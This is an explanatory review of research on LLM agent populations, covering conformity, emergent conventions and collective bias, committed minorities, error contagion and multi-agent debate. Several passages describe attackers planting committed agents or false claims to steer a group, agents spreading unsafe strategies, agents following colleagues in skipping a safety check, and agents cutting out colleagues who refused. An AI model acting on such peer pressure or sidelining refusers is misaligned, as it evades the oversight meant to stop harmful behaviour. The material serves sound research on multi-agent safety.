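In few real teams does every agent see the current view of every other agent. If each agent instead applies the same rule to the average of its four neighbours on a square grid, the exact threshold for β is about 1.76 instead of 1. On a ring, where each agent sees only two neighbours, no finite β keeps a large group in agreement, because separate stretches of the ring can hold different opinions and the borders between them can move freely. A β measured when agents see everyone's views therefore can't be used to predict agreement in another topology without recalculating the threshold.

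Groups of language-model agents do not always reach consensus. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) varied how often agents met others of their own camp. In one setting, 70% of the agents began by strongly disagreeing with a statement. When Llama agents mixed freely across the camps, most came to agree or mildly agree, but the population never reached consensus. Gemma agents hardly changed their opinions, regardless of how often they met the other camp. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) lists studies in which networked agents polarised or formed echo chambers, and one in which a network that had been reaching consensus fragmented after the researchers gave its agents a confirmation bias.

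The experiment also simplifies coordination by giving the agents an arbitrary choice. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That is plausible when the agents share a goal, but we cannot tell from the experiment what happens when their goals compete. De Marzo also calls majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself", since the agents never had to divide work or resist a mistaken majority.

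### Agreement on the wrong answer

Most real choices are not between k and z. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, compare two equally attractive options to a magnet with no outside field. The follow-up by De Marzo and colleagues adds the field, as a bias h towards one option:

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

A bias of 0.2 affects an agent as much as an extra lead of 20 percentage points for the option it prefers. Whether a group can get stuck on the other option depends on both numbers. The state opposed to the bias survives if β is above 1 and

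|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 1.5 the bias has to be smaller than about 0.14, and for β = 3 smaller than about 0.43. Stronger conformity can thus hold a group against a stronger conviction.

The researchers fitted β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. More than 60% of the pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They then took 20 random pairs per model and started groups with 95% of the agents holding the opinion they were biased against. The formula distinguished the groups that kept that opinion from those that returned to the other one. Small changes in the wording of the prompt changed whether some pairs met the condition, so the formula predicts well for a given prompt but less well for a topic in general.

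In this study, a "misaligned" group is one that settles against its own leaning. The pairs of options include cats and dogs, and tea and coffee, where neither answer is false. The researchers also started groups with a majority against their leaning. When Gemma groups started evenly split between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, they consistently followed their bias.

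In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) tested whether models conform on questions that have a correct answer. They adapted Solomon Asch's psychology experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. The researchers showed a model a simple image, such as a colour to match, along with invented wrong answers from up to ten other participants. Models that were nearly always right when alone became unreliable, and some gave the wrong answer almost every time. The effect was much weaker when a fifth of the invented answers were correct, and it almost vanished when half were. Models conformed more when the images were harder.

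This shows that a false majority can sustain itself, but not how one would form. If each agent is nearly always right on its own, independent errors are unlikely to produce a false majority. Forming one takes a hard question, an error that the agents share, or someone who plants the wrong answer.

Not all models conform to a majority. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B almost never followed a unanimous wrong majority on a perceptual question. gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment, which suggests that it was reproducing a result from its training data.

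Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, may reconcile these results. They asked six recent models, from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 and 4 families, to fill a blank in a sentence 100 times, to measure how often each model used each word on its own. Then they told the models that other participants had all chosen a particular word. When that word was one of the model's own less frequent choices, ten participants raised its share by 49 percentage points on average. When the model had never used the word, the rise was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite and zero if it was far in meaning. The same majority may therefore sway a model that is undecided between answers but not one that is sure of its answer.

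The same experiment shows that the formula for P(m) is incomplete. One participant and ten unanimous participants both give m = 1, so with fixed β and h they should have the same effect. But the shift more than doubled, from 22 points with one participant to 49 with ten, and nearly all of the increase came by the fifth participant. For very small groups, the effect therefore depends on the number of participants as well as their share. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could lead a model far from its original view through a series of small, plausible steps. Their participants were invented, so whether a real group would drift like this on its own remains untested.

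## How can a group acquire a bias that its members lack?

In the experiment with the letters k and z, every agent could see the whole group's opinions. Agents that meet only one partner at a time can also come to agree as a group, sometimes on a word that no agent favours individually. Researchers study this with the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995 to explain how a population can develop a shared vocabulary with nobody in charge.

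Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each names a letter from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The program then shows each agent its partner's choice. The prompt lists the agent's last five encounters and instructs it to maximise its own points. It describes a game between two players, so the agent isn't told that it belongs to a group or that its partner keeps changing. Agents get no reward for agreement across the group.

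### How a chance lead becomes a convention

Suppose 24 agents with no preference choose between Q and M, and 14 of them pick M first. Their first choices will split 14:10 or more unevenly, either way, about 54% of the time, so a small lead is normal.

After one encounter, Llama 3.1 70B repeated its letter 99% of the time if it had matched its partner, and switched 97% of the time if it had not. These two tendencies alone would never turn one letter's lead into a convention, because a matched pair keeps its letters and a mismatched pair swaps them, so the totals stay the same.

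The lead can grow because agents remember more than one encounter. An agent's last five partners are a small sample of the group, and the letter that leads in the group also leads in most such samples. If every agent copied the majority of its last five partners, M's expected share would rise from 58% to about 65% once everyone had met five new partners, then to 77%, 92% and 99% with each further set of five. Real models don't follow this rule exactly, but the feedback is similar.

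In the main experiment, groups of 24 agents chose from ten letters. Three of the four models, all from 2023 or 2024, settled on one letter by round 15, and Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 also converged, as did groups that chose from the whole alphabet. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) objects that the experimenters supplied the reward for matching. The result therefore shows that agents can sustain a convention when given a reason to, but not which conventions they would form for their own reasons.

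### Where the bias comes from

If all letters are equally good, each should win equally often. To test this, Ashery and colleagues recorded what each model chose with an empty memory, then ran 40 games per model with only Q and M. Ashery and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives the counts:

| Model | First choices that were M | Games won by M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
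| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first choices differed significantly from an even split, yet M won every game with two of the models. This is a collective bias, a tendency in the group's outcomes that its members' individual preferences do not explain. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

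The cause is visible by an agent's third encounter. If a Llama 3.1 agent first played M while its partner played Q, then played Q while its partner played M, it chooses M next 85% of the time. If the two letters are swapped throughout this history, a neutral agent would choose Q 85% of the time, but Llama 3.1 does so only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the third choice is M in 56% of cases. Later agents then meet M more often, which increases its lead further.

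The members are therefore unbiased only in the sense that they start with no preference. Their responses to experience favour M, which a test with an empty memory cannot detect. This can happen without instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The untuned version of Llama 3.1 was neutral between two random strings at first but chose one of them 63% of the time by its second encounter.

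Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models they asked all described the game as one against a single opponent. The best strategy against a single opponent is to stick with the first letter that works, which would leave different pairs using different letters. The models may still have learned their habits from descriptions of similar games. But the fact that such games end in agreement gives an agent no reason to favour M, so recall explains the convergence better than it explains the bias.

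### How many committed agents can overturn a convention?

Ashery and colleagues also started groups in full agreement, with every agent's memory containing only the same letter, and added agents that always named the other letter. The rest of the group switched to that letter if the number of these committed agents was above a critical level; otherwise the group settled into a mixture of the two.

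| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models give 10% to 40%. Llama 3.1's threshold was zero because a group in full agreement on Q drifted to M with no outside pressure. Comparisons between the language models are rough, because Llama 3 played in a larger group and remembered three encounters instead of five. Also, in a group of 24, a difference of one agent changes the threshold by four percentage points.

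Within each model except Claude, where the two thresholds were equal, the letter that usually won from a neutral start was also harder to dislodge. So an attacker who wants to change a group's convention needs far fewer agents if the group is already biased towards the convention the attacker wants.

### Why larger groups become predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how the bias depends on the number of agents. They used Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, with eleven pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman". Running thousands of live agents would have been too expensive, so they read the probability of each word from the model's output in advance, for every memory an agent could have. The agent and its partner each choose one of two words, so an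 encounter has four possible outcomes, and there are 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters. Simulated agents then chose their words at random according to the recorded probabilities.

In a check on Phi-4, the table differed significantly from the model's written answers for 4 of 64 memories, about as many as chance would produce. Groups of live agents also gave results close to the simulations in the three cases tested. The method requires the model to answer before it reasons, but many working agents reason first.

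The simulations showed three ways in which a group can depart from its members:

- **Amplification:** single agents mildly prefer a word, and the group adopts it much more often than they choose it.
- **Induction:** single agents are neutral, but the group favours one word.
- **Reversal:** the group favours the word that single agents choose less often.

The classic naming game with a fixed individual bias produces only amplification. Induction and reversal arise because a language model's preference changes with its memory. The direction of the group's bias also depends on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but groups of Phi-4 or QwQ agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

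The bias grew with the size of the group until every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. This happens because all agents start with empty memories, which puts the group in the same basin of attraction every time. A basin is the set of states from which the group would agree on a particular word if chance played no part. Chance can push a small group across the border into the other word's basin. In a larger group, individual accidents largely cancel out, and the typical push shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents.

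A simplified version can be worked out by hand. Suppose that a word's initial share follows a bell curve centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), the spread that N fair coin tosses would give. Suppose also that the word wins if this share is above 40%. The table compares this with the results for GPT-4o, which was neutral between "White" and "African":

| Agents | Simplified calculation | Simulated runs that settled on "African" |
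|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 60% |
| 10 | 74% | 72% |
| 100 | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The agreement does not test the theory, because the 40% was chosen to fit, a bell curve approximates coin tosses poorly in groups of 3 or 10, and the true state of the group is the share of agents with each of the 1,365 memories. But the calculation shows how a gradual loss of randomness can look like a new preference. It also suggests why the group size at which outcomes become deterministic varies so much, from 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". The closer the starting point is to the border, the larger the group must be before chance stops mattering. In the simplified calculation, a threshold of 10,000 agents corresponds to a border only about 1.5 percentage points from an even split.

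"Deterministic" here means that no run in 1,000 went the other way, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. It also applies only to groups that start with empty memories. Flint and colleagues' 2025 preprint uses the mean-field approximation to calculate whether each agreement would survive a small disturbance. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs. A large group of these agents would never settle on the weaker word by itself, but would keep using it if someone started the group on that word. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither agreement was stable, and large groups kept using a mixture of the two words.

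The reversal in Llama shows that a pilot with a few agents can give the opposite result to a larger group. Single agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Very small groups agree within a few rounds, while their memories are still nearly empty, so the agents' initial preference has the most influence. Larger groups take longer, so their agents accumulate mixed histories, and Llama responds differently to these.

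Anagnou and Salge argue that above the threshold, the shared word is no longer a norm. They define a norm as one of several outcomes that similar communities could have reached, such as driving on the left or the right. Once every large group settles on the same word, the outcome reflects the model's built-in tendencies, amplified by interaction.

### Misaligned with whom?

Flint and colleagues call these departures "collective misalignment", meaning a mismatch between a group and its own members, which they distinguish from conflict with human values. Their definition covers a Llama group that settles on "gay", even though neither word is a wrong answer in a game without context, but not a group that exactly reproduces an objectionable preference of its members.

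De Marzo and colleagues use the same term with a different baseline, the option a group reaches from a balanced start. By their standard, the Llama group would be aligned, because it arrives at "gay" without any push. To show a conflict with human values, a researcher needs a standard from outside the group, such as the developer's principles that Shen and colleagues used to grade their organizations. The naming game has no such standard, and nobody has shown that its biases carry over to tasks like screening job applicants.

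### Networks, longer lists and human partners

All the agents in these simulations ran the same model, chose between two words and could meet anyone. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead gave the simulated agents fixed neighbours. Among the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the word that usually won stayed the same in 40. The two exceptions both used GPT-4o. In one, "she" beat "he" in every run with 100,000 agents when anyone could meet anyone, but "he" won every run when each agent had only four neighbours.

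Position in the network mattered more for committed agents. On a network of 10,000 agents with a few highly connected hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they held the least connected positions. A single percentage for a model's resistance therefore means little unless we also know which agents interact with each other.

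Longer lists of words have been studied less. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, used ten letters but only 16 agents, too few to locate thresholds in the hundreds or thousands of agents. Passaro and colleagues note that a longer list also lets attackers move a group to their convention indirectly, through a third convention. Groups that combine different models remain largely untested, and they matter because the same pair of words can bias two models in opposite directions.

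People are a further kind of partner. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put humans and agents together in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired participants described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a similarity score. The researchers measured how similar the group's descriptions were at the end:

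| Share of agents | Final similarity, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 4% higher |

When the group included few agents, it agreed on the people's descriptions, which likened the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit. When agents made up 75% of the group, it agreed on lists of triangles and squares, and the people were less satisfied with the result. At proportions in between, neither side adapted fully to the other. The agents began with similar descriptions because they ran the same model, and they changed their descriptions less than the people did.

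These percentages are not reliable thresholds. The 12.5% condition contained three agents in total, a single group, and the statistics for the other mixed conditions are also consistent with one group each. Identical groups can settle on different conventions by chance, so some of the differences may not recur. The result also depends on the model, since the disruption disappeared when a smaller, less consistent one supplied a third of the members.

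*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) supports the finding that people and agents have trouble adapting to each other. In its experiment, pairs of people and pairs of agents developed shared descriptions, but mixed pairs of one person and one agent did not. When the agents were prompted to write more like humans, their messages became about as short as people's, and participants could no longer reliably tell that their partner was an AI. The mixed pairs still shared fewer words and made more mistakes than pairs of people.

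## How do errors and behaviours spread between agents?

In the experiments on conventions, every agent took part from the start, but errors and new habits often begin with a single agent and then either die out or reach much of the group. The simplest model of this spread is a branching process, which epidemiologists use for the first stage of an outbreak.

Suppose that an agent passes an error to k contacts, and that each of them adopts it with probability q and passes it on in the same way. One agent then convinces

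R = kq

others on average. This is the reproduction number. Those R agents convince R² more, and so on, so if R is below 1 the average cascade, including the first agent, contains

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

agents. With five contacts and q = 0.18, R is 0.9 and the average cascade reaches 10 agents. With q = 0.22, R is 1.1 and the sum has no limit. Most cascades still die out, because the first few agents may happen to convince nobody. If the number of agents that each one convinces follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent chance events, the probability s that a cascade in a very large population never dies out satisfies

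s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

For R = 1.1, s is about 18%. An operator who planted five errors in such a system would have a 38% chance of seeing all five die out, and might then conclude that the system was safe. Measuring q directly is also hard, because reliably telling 0.18 from 0.22 takes about 1,600 trials at each setting.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to agents that adopt an unsafe strategy. Here k is the number of agents that one agent hands material to before it corrects itself or somebody stops it, so halving the time to correction halves R. R determines how far an unsafe strategy spreads after a faulty decision seeds it. If each of M decisions goes wrong with probability p, the chance of at least one seed is 1 − (1 − p)^M. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 decisions has an 86% chance of occurring at least once in 200,000,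 so a busy system is likely to produce seeds even when faults are rare.

When a system mixes models, R is the largest eigenvalue of a table showing how many agents of each model an agent of a given model convinces. Suppose an agent of model A convinces four agents of model B and no A's, while a B convinces half an A on average and no B's. The error would not spread in a group of only A's or only B's, but in a mixed group the number of newly convinced agents doubles every two steps, so R is √2, or about 1.4.

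### What experiments with language models have measured

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false claim in one of six agents running xAI's Grok 4.3 and gave each agent two, four or five neighbours. Over 36 tasks, the agent with the false claim convinced an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours respectively, a third of its neighbours in each case.

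This fits R = kq with q = 1/3, but the experiment's design had fixed q. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and the researchers labelled the false claim 80% reliable. The model followed the stated reliabilities every time, so the two agents with the weakest sources adopted the claim and the others never did. In the 12 tasks followed to the end, the claim spread to an average of one further agent when agents had two neighbours, and 1.67 when they had four or five. Since the first agent was sometimes one of the two susceptible ones, an average of 1.67 means the claim reached every agent that could be convinced. An R of 1.67 therefore didn't lead to runaway growth, because no susceptible agents were left.

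The threshold is also less sharp in groups of moderate size. When Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents, an error reached at least seven of them in 5% of runs at R = 0.64 and in 20% at R = 1.2. They also point out that extra links raise R only if each link carries as much as before. If an agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, q falls as k rises and R stays the same.

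Real teams may correct errors very slowly. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim or its conclusion depends on it. They fitted a spreading model to four team layouts. The estimated chance that an agent dropped the claim in a given round was between 0 and 2.5%, and by the end the claim had reached 82% to 100% of the agents. When agents correct so little, even a weak tendency to adopt errors can put a team above the threshold.

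### Percolation

Percolation theory describes the same threshold on a fixed network. Each link between agents is kept with probability q, the chance that an error would cross it. The error reaches exactly those agents connected by a path of kept links to the agent where it began. At low q, the kept links form small separate clusters. Above a critical q, one cluster holds a substantial share of the agents, however large the network.

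The critical value of q depends on the shape of the network. On a large random network where every agent has k links, one link leads back to the agent that supplied the error. Only k − 1 links can spread it further, so the threshold is q = 1/(k − 1). With five links, that is 0.25 instead of 0.20. Loops raise the threshold further, because several paths lead to the same agent. On a square grid, the formula gives 1/3, but the exact threshold is 1/2. On a ring, one broken link on each side stops the error, so it spreads without limit only if q is 1.

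Hubs, by contrast, make it easier for errors to spread. If 90% of the agents have three links and 10% have 23, the average is still five, but the critical q falls to about 0.09. This is because an error that follows a random link often arrives at a hub, which then passes it to many others. This fits the naming-game result that committed agents overturned a convention most easily when they were hubs.

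### Contagion that needs several sources

So far, we have assumed that each contact has a separate chance of passing on the error. Some behaviours may spread only when an agent encounters them from several sources at once. For example, an agent might ignore a suggestion to skip a safety check if it comes from one colleague, but follow it if two colleagues agree.

Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018), in *Simplicial models of social contagion*, modelled this with groups of three. An agent can adopt a behaviour from a single neighbour, and has an additional chance of adopting it when both other members of its group already have. Adopters drop the behaviour at a constant rate. If x is the share of adopters, and the unit of time is how long an agent keeps the behaviour on average, then

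dx/dt = −x + λ₁x(1 − x) + λ₂x²(1 − x)

Here λ₁ measures the influence of single contacts, and λ₂ measures the influence of groups. When x is small, x² is negligible, so λ₁ is the reproduction number.

Without group influence, the share of adopters rises gradually from zero as λ₁ passes 1, and is still only 9% at λ₁ = 1.1. If λ₂ is above 1, the onset is abrupt. When λ₂ = 2.5, for example, and λ₁ rises slowly, a handful of adopters cannot spread the behaviour until λ₁ reaches 1, when the share jumps to 60%. If λ₁ then falls, the adopters sustain one another's behaviour through their groups. Their share shrinks to about 37% and collapses only when λ₁ drops below 2√λ₂ − λ₂, or 0.66.

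When λ₁ is between 0.66 and 1, the outcome depends on how many agents have the behaviour at the start. At λ₁ = 0.75, a behaviour that starts in fewer than 20% of agents dies out, while one that starts in more settles at 50%. A pilot with only a few initial adopters would therefore not reveal that the behaviour can persist in half the group. Simulations using face-to-face contact records from a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school showed the same abrupt onset and hysteresis when group influence was strong.

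According to *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (2024), a behaviour that can spread only through groups hardly ever takes off, so pairwise contacts have to supply the first adopters. How long groups stay together also affects how a behaviour spreads. In *Group dynamics shape contagion onsets and multistable active phases under collective reinforcement*, Lamata-Otín, Malizia and colleagues (2026) let members swap between groups and found that, with strong reinforcement, faster swapping could turn a gradual onset into an abrupt one. But with group sizes and swapping rates from real social settings, an abrupt onset required much stronger reinforcement than earlier models had suggested.

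Language models show this kind of reinforcement in some experiments and not in others. On the majority-following curve with β = 2, an agent has a 4% chance of picking an option held by 10% of the others and a 17% chance of picking one held by 30%, so tripling the supporters roughly quadruples the chance. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment with invented participants, ten supporters had little more than twice the effect of one. The agents in the first case also saw an opposing majority, which may explain the difference.

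### A large society with little conversation

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had 1.6 million registered agents. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that about 174,000 of these agents appeared in the record of posts and comments and that 93.5% of posts had no reply.

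Most of the discussions that did form had at least three participants, but a few very active agents dominated them. Lu and colleagues scored each discussion by how similar its members were in the number of discussions they joined. The score is 1 if all members are equally active and approaches 0 if one very active agent is grouped with agents that appear almost nowhere else. Moltbook averaged 0.41, compared with 0.52 for Reddit and 0.69 for people at a conference. Lu and colleagues call this pattern "topological collapse" because the apparent group discussions work like broadcasts, and they argue that it prevents norms from spreading.

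Moltbook is good evidence that large numbers of agents do not produce collective behaviour by themselves. Lu and colleagues' proposed cause, a shortage of true groups, is less certain, partly because of their own simulations. Among 100 rule-based agents, a norm that 5% held at the start reached 91% when agents met in pairs but only 2% when they met in threes. With 15% at the start, the groups of three reached 97%. They need this critical mass because an agent in a group of three adopts the norm only if both others have. Pairs spread the norm more easily from a small start, so a shortage of true groups does not explain why a norm would fail to spread on Moltbook.

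Lu and colleagues also ran discussions with 22 language models and report that the scores for group structure did not depend on the model, as expected, because the researchers decided who met whom. Behaviour, however, differed greatly between models. Under identical conditions, adoption of a proposed norm ended near zero with GLM-5 and near 100% with GPT-5.4, so the choice of model matters as well as the topology.

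The Moltbook data show which agents joined which discussions but not whether any behaviour spread, and agents may have read posts without replying. Two thirds of the active agents also showed at least one sign of being puppet accounts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that, with a single platform, they could not separate the effect of the agents from that of Moltbook's feed. The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem was less than a hundredth the size of Moltbook's active population, but its agents shared a task and a database.

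### Traces in a shared environment

Writing notes in such a database is a form of stigmergy, coordination through traces that agents leave in their environment. For example, an ant that finds food leaves a scent trail on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it, and it fades once they stop renewing it.

An error in a trace, such as a note, can spread more the longer the trace lasts. If r agents read a note each hour and the note lasts T hours, it has rT readers. If a fraction q of them believe it and write a similar note, each note leads to an average of R = qrT new ones. Suppose two agents an hour read a false note and one reader in 20 believes it and writes a similar one. The error dies out if notes last less than 10 hours and can spread if they last longer. Agents can also keep reading and believing a note after its author has noticed the mistake.

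Khushiyant (2025), in *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems*, proposes a critical density of agents above which traces can coordinate a group:

critical density = μ/(α⟨k⟩)

Here μ is the rate at which traces fade, α is the rate at which agents take in information, and ⟨k⟩ is the average number of interactions per agent. For simulated agents that followed fixed rules and looked for food on a grid, the formula gave 0.23 agents per cell.

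Khushiyant compared agents that had only traces with agents that also had a memory. When agents were scarce, those with only traces did worse than agents that moved at random. On a small grid, at a density of 0.05, agents with memory collected 52 units of food each, against 29 for those with only traces, but at 0.25 the figures were 17 and 15. On larger grids, the agents with only traces scored better overall, though they still found less food. Khushiyant puts the crossover there at a density of about 0.20, within 13% of the predicted 0.23. However, 0.20 was the lowest density in that comparison, and traces were already well ahead, so the crossover could be far lower. The simulations support the idea that traces become more useful as agents become denser, but they do not establish that the crossover is at 0.23.

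### When messages remove errors

Communication can also lower the reproduction number of errors. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 40 agents searched for a hidden combination, such as the settings that cause a fault in an aircraft collision-avoidance program. Each agent kept a list of partial answers. In every round, the agents ran tests and deleted the answers that the results ruled out. Each surviving answer then branched into two, each with one more component. Adding a component cannot correct a wrong answer, so all answers built from a wrong one are also wrong.

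The researchers count all the wrong answers on the agents' lists, and count an answer twice if two agents hold it. Suppose that a report from one neighbour eliminates a given wrong answer with probability p. If an agent hears from d neighbours, each wrong answer leaves on average

R = 2(1 − p)^d

wrong answers in the next round. With p = 0.1, R is 1.06 for six neighbours and 0.96 for seven. The critical communication degree is the number of neighbours at which wrong answers neither multiply nor shrink over the whole search. With more neighbours, the wrong lineages tend to die out. Physicists call a state that a system cannot leave, such as the extinction of a lineage, an absorbing state.

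To estimate the critical degree, Zheng and colleagues ran searches with 0, 8, 16, 24 and 39 neighbours. For each round, they divided the number of wrong offspring, excluding those with only correct parents, by the number of wrong answers at the start. They then averaged the logarithms of these ratios and interpolated to find where the average crossed zero. Rule-based agents came close to the theory. The results for two of the four language models were:

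| | Toy puzzle | Collision-avoidance program | Physical law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 6.1 | 10.9 | 6.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna, automatic reports | 6.9 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, free to choose what to report | 7.1 | 13.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, automatic reports | 6.6 | 12.9 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, free to choose what to report | 16.0 | 29.2 | 17.1 |

Qwen needed so many more neighbours when it could choose what to share because it passed on only 36% of its negative results, compared with 84% for GPT-6 Luna, and other agents need those results to delete wrong answers. The small differences in the table mean little because every value below 8 is a linear interpolation between the results for zero and eight neighbours.

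More reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Luna's critical degree or left it about the same. The theory assumes that agents choose their tests at random, but agents that reasoned more converged on the same, most informative tests. On the collision-avoidance task, the average number of different components they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3, so they got less new information from their neighbours' reports. Individual agents were still at least as likely to complete the search when they reasoned more. A high critical degree therefore shows that a group gains less from each link, but it does not show that the group fails more often.

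### Where the comparison with disease fails

Errors do not spread between agents exactly as viruses do, because an agent may reject a message after reading it. In Niu and colleagues' experiment, the stated reliability of the sources determined the outcome in every case. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's, whether the same majority swayed a model depended on how plausible the word was to that model. A team therefore has no single R for all errors, and an R measured with one false claim may not apply to another.

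Memory also affects how errors spread. An agent that has rejected a claim for a good reason will probably reject it again, so ten messages from one neighbour are not ten independent chances to persuade it. Recovery may be temporary. Wu and colleagues assume no permanent immunity, and in their model an agent becomes susceptible again when someone resets its session. If the reset also erases the agent's record of why the claim was wrong, the agent may adopt the same error from the next message that repeats it.

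Agents can also change their contacts. During an epidemic, people tend to avoid the sick, which lowers R. In the consulting organizations that Shen and colleagues studied, agents stopped emailing colleagues who had refused to take part, which cut out the members most likely to stop the behaviour. Suppose an agent has five contacts, two who always refuse and three who each adopt the behaviour with a probability of 0.3, so R is 0.9. If the agent replaces the two who refuse with others like the remaining three, R rises to 1.5, although no agent has become easier to persuade.

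Agents that run the same model can make the same mistake without any contact, so counting the affected agents does not show whether the mistake spread between them. An investigator can estimate how often it arises independently by giving the same task to isolated agents and checking how many make the mistake.

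## When can a group do what its members cannot?

Running agents in isolation also helps to explain a group's successes, because some successes don't require the members to interact. A group can outperform a single agent in four ways: it makes more attempts, divides the labour, has members check one another's work, and pools facts that are spread among them.

Extra attempts need no interaction between agents, but they do need a way to choose among the results, such as a vote or a test. Dividing the labour needs a little interaction to assign the pieces and assemble the results. Its main benefit is often speed, since one agent could do the pieces in turn if it had enough time and could keep all the material in view. Checking and pooling work only if agents pass information to each other. The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem divided its labour, pooled its notes and used Lean as an outside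 checker.

### Matching the computation

Suppose five agents answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise their own twice. That takes 15 calls to a model, and the later calls are longer because the agents also read messages. If this debate beats a single call, the extra computation may be the reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, an audit of published comparisons, calculates how many independent answers would use as many tokens as a debate among K agents over T rounds:

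k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model generates rather than reads in the prompt. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, k is 15 + 8 = 23. A fair baseline for this debate is therefore a vote among 23 independent answers.

Whether debate among agents seems to help can depend on what it is compared with. In data that PACE takes from Choi and colleagues (2025), covering 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single call was right 67.0% of the time on average and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. Half of the gap between voting and debate comes from one model's results on arithmetic, where debate cut accuracy from 99% to 76%.

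The debate and the vote don't have to use exactly the same amount of computation. If the vote does at least as well as the debate without using more computation, the discussion was not worth running. To credit the discussion with a gain, a researcher has to show that the debate beats an alternative that had at least as much computation.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to 516 team configurations from nine studies. Compared with repeated sampling or a single agent on a matched budget, the teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average and did no better in 74% of comparisons. Of the 123 configurations that had beaten a single call, 53 were no longer ahead when compared with repeated sampling. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, so the average does not describe the whole field.

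### One task gains, another loses

Early work suggested that adding agents generally helps. In 2024, Qian and colleagues proposed that performance grows with the number of agents along a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. If so, an ability could appear quite suddenly once a team is large enough. The claim rests on models that are now old, and later researchers found no universal pattern of this kind.

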